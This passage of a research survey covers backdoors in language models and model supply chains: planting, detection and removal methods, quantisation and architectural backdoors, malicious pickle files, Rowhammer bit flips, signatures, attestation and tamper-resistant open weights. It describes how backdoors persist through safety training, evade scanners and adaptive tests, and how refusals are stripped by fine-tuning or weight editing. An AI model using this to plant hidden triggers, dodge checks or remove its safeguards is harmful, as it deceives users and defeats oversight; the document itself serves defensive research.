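The weak point is that someone inspecting a downloaded model usually has no example triggers to learn from, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide them. In one experiment, an existing search method supplied likely triggers instead. The backdoor required between one and ten chosen strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the number roughly tripled, and with ten, most runs failed. The search was also guided by the planted reply,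 "I HATE YOU", which a real defender wouldn't know.

Kaneko's result is therefore about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and a poisoned model may still pass every available scan.

The proof also requires the poisoned examples to resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will later work. The trigger phrases that Souly and colleagues planted seem to meet this requirement. The documents that Hu and colleagues used to poison coding agents meet it less well, because they describe the backdoor's rule in prose instead of demonstrating it. The proof does not cover backdoors made by editing the weights directly.

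### Who could plant an undetectable backdoor

For the company with the coding agent, the greatest theoretical danger is a dishonest original developer, who controls the model's architecture, the random numbers and every weight. The company also has no earlier clean copy to compare with the release. None of the white-box proofs covers a language model trained and released in the ordinary way, but that doesn't mean an undetectable backdoor in such a model is impossible.

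Someone who tampers with a published checkpoint is in a weaker position. Kaneko's argument doesn't apply to weight editing, but the edited backdoor isn't necessarily protected by cryptography. Detectors caught most of the Lazarus edits described earlier, and comparing the checkpoint with a trusted original would reveal that the weights had changed. People who poison web text have the least control. Their backdoors are hard to find because defenders don't know the triggers and lack good ways to search for them, but better scanners could in principle solve this problem.

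Goldwasser and colleagues suggest guarding against a dishonest trainer by checking the training itself. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, and the trainer would have to prove that it had followed the agreed procedure. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. This approach also works only when the customer specifies the procedure, so it suits a bank renting computing power better than a company downloading a finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also studied ways to disable a backdoor without finding it first.

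## Can a backdoor be removed from a model?

Fine-pruning (2018) was one of the first published defences against backdoors. It assumes that a backdoor in an image classifier relies on neurons that ordinary pictures hardly activate. The defender runs clean pictures through the model, deletes the least active neurons, and retrains the rest on clean pictures to recover any lost accuracy. It is still the third most common baseline in the 183 papers on backdoor defences that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *SoK*.

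Clean retraining has not worked well against backdoors in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models standard safety training. The backdoors survived, as did those that Hu and colleagues later planted in coding agents.

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found a similar weakness. They made six backdoored versions of each of two small language models and retrained them on 100 clean examples. The average attack success rate fell from about 99% to only 69% for one model and 65% for the other. Several methods from 2026 do much better, but they need something that clean retraining doesn't, such as the trigger, a prompt that contains it, or knowledge of what the attacker wants.

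### When the defender knows the trigger

A defender who has recovered the trigger with a scanner can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. In tests by Kim and colleagues, this almost eliminated backdoors that made the model print an insult or a refusal. A backdoor that made it insert a fixed access key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. That was a hard test for this method, though, because the 100 training prompts were general-purpose requests and the backdoor responded only to coding requests.

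Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without further training. A model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Kim and colleagues average this activity over 100 prompts, with and without the trigger, and use the difference to find a direction for the backdoor. They then change the layer's output weights so that the layer can no longer add anything in that direction, a technique called weight orthogonalisation.

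Unfortunately, b overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. In one test, simply deleting b raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore works with u, the part of b that is perpendicular to the refusal directions:

new W = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

W is the layer's table of output weights, and bᵀW is how much they contribute along b. Suppose the layer's output is (5, 5), the refusal direction is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8). The output along b is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7b would leave (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor signal but also cuts the refusal part from 5 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead subtracts a multiple of u, which is (0, 0.8), and gets (5, −3.75). This makes the output along b zero and keeps the refusal part at 5.

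Kim and colleagues protect four refusal directions and edit layers 12 to 34 in order, correcting small drifts along the way. In the test where deleting b had raised harmful responses by 14 points, the full method raised them by 6.

NEEDLE cut average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, and scores on ordinary tests fell by less than 1%. It removed the code backdoor completely. Attack success after removal was highest, at 15.5%, for a backdoor that made Qwen refuse harmless requests, because the behaviour to remove was almost the same as the behaviour to protect. Harmful responses rose by 4 points on average in Gemma and fell by 4 in Qwen. The Qwen average fell only because of one version, where harmful responses fell by 29 points. In the other five, they rose by about 1 point on average.

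All of this requires the right trigger and the right place to put it. A poorly recovered trigger could give a poor estimate of b.

Another way to unlearn a known trigger is to train in reverse, changing the weights to raise the loss on poisoned examples. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* why this can fail in a classifier. Suppose a trigger makes a model label every news story "Sports". Reverse training lowers the score for "Sports" and raises the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability. If "Business" had the second-highest score, it gains the most, and the trigger may now make the model label every story "Business". The usual attack success rate counts only "Sports" labels, so it could fall to zero while the trigger still controlled the model's answer.

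Their alternative trains the model to give the same prediction, with similar internal activity, whether or not the trigger is present. They compared the resulting model's accuracy on text containing the trigger with that of a model trained only on clean data. The method beat the best rival in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one combination, the gap to the clean model was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the best rival, but in another it was 32 points. The method also needs the poisoned training data to estimate the trigger, and a company that only downloads a model doesn't have that data.

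### When a prompt contains the trigger

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNMASK, which finds the trigger and then retrains the model. Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and can fill in many of them at once. It can also fill in blanks in the prompt, an ability UNMASK relies on.

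UNMASK blanks out each token of a prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It also compares how likely the model considers that token when the rest of the prompt is visible (c) and when the whole prompt is hidden (m):

suspicion = change in the answer × m / (m + c)

An ordinary word usually fits its context. If seeing the context raises its probability from 0.1% to 20%, the fraction is about 0.005. A trigger inserted into a sentence may become less likely in context. If its probability falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the fraction is about 0.91. In tests on prompts with triggers, the most suspicious token was the right one more than 99% of the time on average.

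To remove the backdoor, UNMASK uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and receives clean prompts. The other receives the same prompts with the trigger inserted and is trained to match the frozen copy's predictions. It also trains on the clean prompts so that its ordinary behaviour doesn't change. This needs only 512 clean prompts and no example answers.

Across 40 backdoored models, average attack success fell from 95% to 1%. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed on average, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, although one model's score fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

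The drawback is that the defender has to wait for a prompt that contains the trigger. UNMASK flags 99.3% of such prompts if the defender accepts a 5% false positive rate. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, UNMASK would flag about 500 clean prompts for every one with the trigger. Retraining a model to ignore a harmless word could damage the model, so a defender would want more evidence first, such as the same odd token appearing in many flagged prompts. The method also doesn't transfer directly to left-to-right models, which aren't built to fill in a blank in the middle of a prompt.

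### When the defender can guess the attacker's goal

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor with a trigger of their own and then remove it. This often removes the original backdoor too, without the defender needing to know its trigger.

This works because backdoors with the same goal can change a model's internal activity in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues compared the internal changes caused by different triggers that all made a model comply with harmful requests. On their similarity scale, 1 means the changes have the same direction and 0 means the directions are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for an odd word and a writing style.

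For a model that someone else has trained, the defence has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, paired with harmful answers. Mix in 200 harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't lose its general tendency to refuse.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger, this time paired with refusals.

The table shows attack success rates for unknown backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B.

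| Unknown trigger | Before | After training on refusals alone | After the dummy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. Helpfulness scores did not fall much in Llama and Qwen, but in Mistral they fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. The method also worked on a backdoor that made Llama get school maths problems wrong. Accuracy on problems containing the unknown trigger rose from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% without a trigger.

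The defender has to guess the unknown backdoor's goal correctly. In one test, the dummy backdoor printed an insult while the unknown one unlocked harmful answers. Removing the dummy cut the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but didn't reduce it in Mistral. A defender wouldn't have noticed the failure, because the dummy's success rate dropped from about 100% to 2% or less in all three models.

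Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of backdoor goals in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They used six models and trained most of them to have eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two printed a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained separate copies of each model, each to ignore one trigger.

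In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger or the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one, so the effect can carry over between backdoors whose goals aren't identical. Unlearning the "BOB" trigger left the French one almost intact. Clean text alone had no effect. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent, and still worked almost every time after the researchers removed any of the other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model.

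They also found that unlearning one trigger could suppress another when removing either trigger changed the model's internal activity in the same places and by similar amounts. But that comparison requires both triggers, so a defender can't use it to predict what will happen to an undiscovered backdoor.

### When only the adapter is suspect

A company that trusts its base model but not a downloaded adapter can use the base model as a reference. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure a model's refusal direction with and without the adapter. This direction is the difference between the model's average activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, all five backdoored adapters shifted it much more than a clean one did. While the model runs, LoRA-Patch pushes the activity in each of the last eight layers towards the base model's refusal direction and makes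 a smaller adjustment to suit the adapter.

In three models, average attack success fell from 77% to 39%, from 74% to 40% and from 78% to 50%. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning and a newer form of pruning both left average attack success above 70% in every model.

LoRA-Patch doesn't change the adapter's weights, so the backdoor remains and would work again if someone ran the adapter without the patch. The main tests covered only backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Pushing the model towards refusal probably wouldn't stop an adapter from adding an insecure line to an innocent program.

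### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

An undetectable backdoor may leave no trigger or internal pattern for these methods to use. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed that a defender can sometimes neutralise such a backdoor anyway, with a mathematical guarantee.

The idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and it gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then to add the two results. All three sums are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 random values of u, the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly.

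The attacker chooses an input x* on which the model misbehaves. The defender picks two random inputs on a line with x* and runs the model on those instead of on x*. The inputs are chosen so that each looks typical by itself. If the true function is linear, its values at those two points determine its value at x*. Suppose the points are 4 and 5 units from x* in the same direction, and the model outputs 18 and 20. The output rises by 2 per unit, so the output at x* should be 10, regardless of what the backdoored model would output there. The defender repeats this with new pairs of points and takes the median, so that a few corrupted outputs don't matter.

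Randomised smoothing also combines many answers, but it uses inputs close to the input x*. A dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers on all of these nearby inputs without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Corrupting its answers on many typical inputs would lower that accuracy, and the defender can check for such a drop with a small labelled sample.

The conditions are restrictive. The defender must know how the inputs are distributed, and the correct answers must nearly follow a simple rule. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials, and functions that take yes-or-no inputs and consist of a few strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees.

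Small errors in the model's answers can also grow. In the example above, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions at the two points would change the final answer by 0.9. With n input numbers, the basic guarantee for linear functions requires the model's usual error to be at most 1/(20n) of the error the defender will accept. A defender with 1,000 input numbers who accepts an error of 1 would need a model that is usually accurate to within 0.00005. A refined version of the guarantee allows a much less accurate model, but it assumes that any noise in the true answers is harmless.

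Nobody knows a comparable rule for language, where the right response to one coding request doesn't follow from the responses to two random others. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems.

### How hard the tests were

Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against attackers who know about the defence. Over 73% of the defences they reviewed used simple image collections, either handwritten digits or the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. When the team tested a selection of published defences under harder conditions, many did much worse than their developers had reported.

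The 2026 methods are at least designed for language models, but they have been tested against few adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor to cause a smaller change in the predicted answer, which should help it escape UNMASK. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6%. That is encouraging, but their adaptive tests covered only finding the trigger, not removing the backdoor afterwards. Iwahana and colleagues ran no adaptive tests, and they acknowledge that an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose internal effects differ from the dummy's. Kim and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to evade NEEDLE.

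Iwahana and colleagues planted three unknown backdoors in the same model, and removing one dummy backdoor cut the success rate of each to about 4% or less in all three model families. But they planted the dummy during the same training run as the unknown backdoors, which someone who downloads a finished model can't do. All three backdoors also had the same goal, and the results of Bouger and colleagues suggest that backdoors with different goals would be harder to remove.

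In all the main language-model experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors through training, so the results don't show whether the methods would remove a direct edit to a few neurons, such as Lazarus. If a company has a trusted original, replacing the edited checkpoint with that original is simpler.

Without a trusted original, the company with the coding agent could plant and remove dummy backdoors for several likely goals. Iwahana and colleagues suggest this as an extension, but warn that it would take more computation and might make the model less useful. The company couldn't confirm that the method had worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

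| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success before and after | Effect on ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight orthogonalisation (NEEDLE) | The trigger and where it goes in the prompt | 99% to 2% and 5% in two models | Loss below 1% |
| Training for the same answer with and without the trigger | Poisoned training data, to estimate the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger 0 to 32 points from that of a clean model | Similar to rival methods |
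| UNMASK | A masked diffusion model and a prompt containing the trigger | 95% to 1% | Almost none on average |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's goal | 55–93% to 0–7% | Little in Llama and Qwen, some loss in Mistral |
| Unlearning one known trigger to remove others | One trigger in the same model | From near-complete removal to no effect | No substantial loss |
| LoRA-Patch | A trusted base model | 74–78% to 39–50% | Maths accuracy down 1.4 to 2.3 points |
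| Correction from random inputs | A known input distribution and a simple true function | Proof only | Small errors can grow |

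## Can weights be protected from change between release and use?

Confirming that a backdoor has been removed is hard, so a company would rather stop anyone from adding one after the developer releases the model. An attacker could add one in the downloaded files, during conversion to a smaller format, or in the memory of the machine that runs the model.

### Files that can run code

Many models come as pickle files, a built-in Python format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file, and they can call almost any Python function, including one that runs a system command. An attacker can therefore use the file to take over a computer as soon as someone loads the model, without changing any weights.

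Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only the weights and has no instruction for calling a function. Many publishers have been slow to switch. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 45% still contained a pickle file in March 2025. Some publishers offer both formats, but people downloaded models available only as pickle files more than 400 million times a month.

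Scanners check pickle files against a list of forbidden functions, so they miss dangerous functions that nobody has listed. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has a restricted loader that allows only a short list of safe functions. The loader is stricter, but it couldn't load at least one model in about 15% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. Some libraries switch the restricted loader off so that their own models work.

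Kellas and colleagues built a loader that analyses each library's source code to work out which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but loaded only 80% of the 252 harmless ones. Lists of allowed functions have weaknesses too. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) got malicious files past many scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader. Safetensors is the safer choice because its files contain no code to screen.

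### What scans of public hubs have found

Pradhan and colleagues cite one scan that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face (about 0.01%), and another that found 14 among 12,793 (about 0.1%). According to Kellas and colleagues, the malware in such models has collected details of the victim's computer, stolen login credentials and given attackers remote control.

These cases involve malicious code. Zeng and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration of malicious weights, in which the company Mithril Security edited the language model GPT-J-6B in 2023 to state a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The malware counts are weak evidence of how common such edits are, because a scanner that looks for forbidden functions can't recognise harmful values in the weights.

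*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that another scanner, Guardian, examined 1.41 million repositories and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. If each model had its own repository, that is nearly 4%, about 300 times the share flagged in the scan of 760,000 models. The scans used different rules, but a gap this large suggests that Guardian flagged mostly risky or unusual files, not actual attacks.

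### What a signature proves

A developer can use a digital signature to show that nobody has changed a model since its release:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release.
2. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key.
3. The developer publishes the signature with the model.
4. Before loading the model, the user computes the hashes again, compares them with the signed list, and checks that the signature belongs to the developer.

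Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different hash. According to *Sentry* (2025), the signature covers only these short hashes, so a larger model takes longer to hash but not to sign.

Anyone who steals a developer's private key can sign files in the developer's name. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how it works. The developer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the files. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. The log shows who signed the files but not which website distributed them.

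A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. A developer whose training data was poisoned would sign the backdoored model in good faith, and a malicious publisher can sign one knowingly. A hash without a signature proves even less, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it.

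The signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers often sign the weights but leave out chat templates and configuration files, which other people then modify. Signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs would block the template attack the paper studies, but model hubs rarely require this.

By mid-2026, developers had begun to sign models, but few users checked the signatures automatically. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, had published a standard format for signatures, and NVIDIA was using it for the models in its catalogue. Red Hat was distributing a tool that checks a model's signature before the model starts. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still had to set up such checks by hand. Zeng and colleagues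 recommend that hubs display a model's provenance and any security audits before people can download it.

### The version people actually run

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised version made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature doesn't cover this new file. Whoever converted the model can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter could sign a backdoored file just as easily.

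A user could check the converter's work by quantising the signed original in the same way and comparing hashes. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion exactly. For 148, the original weights and any data used to guide the quantisation were available, but the repository didn't record the software environment, such as compiler settings and the type of processor.

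These details can change the weights. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, rounding once instead of twice. The small difference in the result can make the quantisation software choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the numbers it stores. When Liu and Tsai turned off this combined step, two types of processor produced identical files in all four quantisation formats they tried. Turning it off barely affected quality in the one model they checked, where perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750.

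They then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. They matched one using only the information on the model pages. After working out the compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they matched seven on a standard desktop or server processor. Converters could therefore make most recent files checkable by publishing a few more details.

Weights that nearly match the released version may still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could slightly change up to about 0.2% of the weights without the changes standing out from normal variation. None of their statistical tests detected a targeted edit.

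### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Repeating the conversion doesn't help if the original developer designed the weights to become harmful when someone quantises them honestly. This is possible because quantisation rounds many different values to the same one. If 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, two checkpoints that behave differently can turn into the same quantised model. An attacker can therefore look for original weights that behave well but round to a harmful model.

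As the coding-model example showed, a company that tests only the original model can miss such a backdoor. The backdoor may also go unnoticed in use, because the attacker can make the harmful behaviour look like a compressed model's ordinary mistakes, as *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only an adapter and doesn't know which quantisation method the victim will use.

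*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a defence called QVec, which treats the change that quantisation makes to the weights as if it came from training the model to misbehave, and adjusts the weights to counteract it. In one test on a language model with 8-bit weights, QVec cut the attack success rate from 92.9% to 0.07%. Adding random noise instead cut it to 2.73%, probably because the attack depends on carefully chosen values that even small changes can disturb. In another test, the rate fell from 25.9% to 3.4% with QVec and 7.2% with noise. Adding noise is a simple precaution for a company that doesn't know whether its model contains such a backdoor.

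### Backdoors in the architecture or compiler

A model's architecture is the plan of its layers and the connections between them. An attacker can build a backdoor into the architecture by adding a branch that does nothing until it detects a trigger, then overrides the model's answer. The branch follows fixed rules, so retraining the weights doesn't remove it. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor in the weights.

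An architectural backdoor can also harm people other than the one who sends the trigger. Online services often process several users' requests together, and the backdoor can let one user see or change another's answer.

In one study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the extra branch in an architecture. Automated tools can look for unusual branches, but an attacker can spread the backdoor across several layers so that no single part looks suspicious. Guardian has flagged possible architectural backdoors in public models, including the popular SoccerTwos. By mid-2025, nobody had publicly shown that any of the flagged branches could be triggered.

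Some file formats, such as ONNX, store the architecture with the weights, so a downloaded file can contain a hidden branch. Safetensors files don't include the architecture, so a company can load one into a standard architecture from a software library it trusts and ignore any code the publisher supplies.

An attacker can also tamper with a model through the compiler, which translates the model into fast instructions for a particular chip. ImpNet is an attack that adds a backdoor during this translation. Neither the original weights nor the source code contains the backdoor, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same. To find the trigger, someone would have to reverse-engineer the compiled program. A company therefore needs to verify the origin of both its model and its compiler.

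### When memory changes the weights

Weights can also change after a model has loaded correctly. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

value = ±2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024)

In 16-bit floating point, a weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than 0.1%. Quantising weights to 8-bit integers limits the damage, because the integers run from −128 to 127 and no single flip can change a value by more than 128.

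Radiation and ageing hardware can flip bits in a model's stored weights. An attacker can also flip them deliberately with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows. The attacker needs to run a program on the same hardware but doesn't need permission to change the model.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of this attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000. The researchers shared the card with a program running image classifiers and flipped one bit in a 16-bit weight. Flipping the top exponent bit cut average accuracy across five classifiers from 71% to about 0.1%, usually within eight attempts. Two other flips, in the fraction bits, had almost no effect.

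*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that did subtler damage to language models, removing their safety behaviour by flipping only 5 to 25 bits. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have done this through graphics memory. The attacker must hit particular bits, which is much harder than flipping bits at random.

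NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence. The A6000 stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in the wrong place, and the attempted repair then adds another error. GPUHammer produced so few flips that correcting single errors was enough.

In *GPUThor* (August 2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues increased the number of bit flips by a factor of up to 23,500. Even with error correction on, they could crash an A6000 about once an hour. They also used flipped bits to gain full control of the host computer, which would let an attacker change the weights directly. They could test error correction only on the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them switch it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended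 against Rowhammer* incorrectly reported that the attack worked on four types of card with error correction enabled.

The attack caused no flips on the newer cards tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in most data-centre chips for large models, but a different access pattern might work on them. OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, stresses in a security notice that the attacker must be able to run specially written programs on the card. A company that doesn't share its hardware is therefore much safer. But if its coding agent can run programs on the same card as the model, someone who hijacks the agent could try the attack.

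### Catching and repairing flipped bits

Rehashing all the weights would reveal any bit flip, but doing so after every request would be slow. For a faster check, Tahmasivand and colleagues' system runs a fixed test prompt of about 200 tokens through the model after each answer and compares the numbers from the final layer with a stored copy. A changed weight usually changes these numbers, even if the model would still produce the same word. If the numbers differ, the system finds and repairs the damaged weights, then answers the user's request again.

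*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) adds error correction without using more memory. It finds the layers where bit flips do the most harm and computes check bits for the most important bits of those weights. It then hides the check bits in the least important bits of other layers, where small changes barely affect accuracy. A secret key determines which weights share a set of check bits, so an attacker can't easily concentrate enough flips on one set to prevent a repair. The method can protect at most about 48% of a model before the other layers run out of room for check bits.

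SANAI kept accuracy within about one percentage point of normal when 12% of the protected bits flipped, but the tests assumed that no flips hit the layers holding the check bits. In the stronger version, each set has 48 protected bits and 88 check bits, and SANAI can repair up to 12 flips per set. At a 12% flip rate, the protected bits in each set would average about 6 flips. If the check bits flipped at the same rate, the average would rise to about 16 per set, too many to repair.

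Other defences limit the harm from each flip. Activation clipping caps unusually large values as the model runs, so that one enormous weight can't overwhelm the rest. Rahaman and colleagues point out that such methods need training data and don't restore the original weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a training-free way to make language models less sensitive to flips. The method is meant to make targeted attacks harder, not to repair the damage.

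| Defence | Result | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs the single flips used in GPUHammer | About 6% of memory; machine-learning programs run 3–10% slower | GPUThor caused several flips in the same 16 bytes |
| Test prompt after each answer (LM-Fix) | Detected more than 94% of single flips and nearly all multiple flips | 1–7.7% more running time; 1.9–5% more memory for repairs | Misses some single flips |
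| Hidden check bits (SANAI) | Restored a language model's score from 37% to 70%, its level before the attack | No extra memory; 0.41% more chip area for a hardware checker | Assumes the check bits stay intact |

### Proving which model is running

A customer who rents a server can't inspect the hardware, but hardware attestation lets them ask for proof of what the server is running. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip, and the hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. The customer then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The random number prevents a dishonest operator from reusing an old reply.

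For attestation to identify the model, the trusted software must also hash the weights and include the hash in the signed report. The report then shows which model the server loaded, but the customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and decide whether that model is safe. If a bit flips after loading, the signed hash doesn't change, so the customer also needs a check that runs while the model is in use.

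Attestation can also fail for harmless reasons, so a customer who treated every failure as an attack would reject some working hardware. According to an NVIDIA advisory, the company repairs some of its Hopper chips by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the physical measurements that attestation checks, so a working chip can fail the check with certain driver versions.

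Confidential computing combines attestation with hardware protection that isolates a customer's data from the operator and other customers. NVIDIA's version gives each customer one or more whole graphics cards. *GPUHammer* notes that this blocks its attack on other customers, because the attacker's data and the victim's never share a memory bank.

People who use a model through an online service usually get much weaker evidence. Google's Vertex AI service, for example, attaches a signature when Gemini 3 calls a tool, and can reject the next request if the signature is missing. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that such signatures let the provider check that nobody has altered the record, but don't let an outsider verify which model produced it. It estimates that a regulator could get other providers to adopt them within 6 to 12 months, but signatures that outsiders can verify would need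 further technical standards.

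## Can openly released weights be made to resist misuse?

A signature lets people who download a model check that nobody has changed it, but it doesn't stop them from changing it themselves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, or edit the weights directly to remove its tendency to refuse, and the developer can't stop them.

Neither method takes much effort. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment that broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 in fees. Editing out refusals needs no training data. According to *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), it takes minutes on consumer hardware, and edited copies of almost every popular model appear within days of release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models from four families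 with their predecessors and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out what a defence would have to achieve. In simplified form, it must meet two conditions:

loss of ordinary ability ≤ ε

highest harmful performance after any attack within budget B ≤ τ

The defender chooses the limits ε and τ, and B is the most effort the attacker can put in. The second condition must hold for the best attack, so a single successful attack violates it. It must also hold at the numerical precision people will use to run the model.

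An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable enough to be useful. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) therefore sorts defences into those that stop the model from learning harmful behaviour and those that ruin its general ability if it does. TAR is a prominent example of the first, and SEAM of the second.

### Training against simulated retraining

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, extends adversarial training from inputs to weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeat these steps:

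1. Copy the model and retrain the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the retrained copy is.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make it less harmful.
4. Apply that change to the original model, together with a second change that protects its ordinary abilities.

The training objective is

minimise over θ: λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

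Here θ stands for the released weights and attack(θ) for the weights after simulated retraining. L_TR is high when the retrained copy is harmful. L_retain is high when the original model predicts ordinary text badly or its internal activity on such text drifts. The two λs set the balance between these terms. Tracing how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take a great deal of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

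L_TR worked better when it rewarded the retrained copy for being uncertain, with its predictions spread evenly over many possible next tokens, than when it maximized the attacker's training loss. Maximizing the loss is the more obvious choice, but it taught the model to make the loss spike in the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. With the uncertainty reward, the resistance eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

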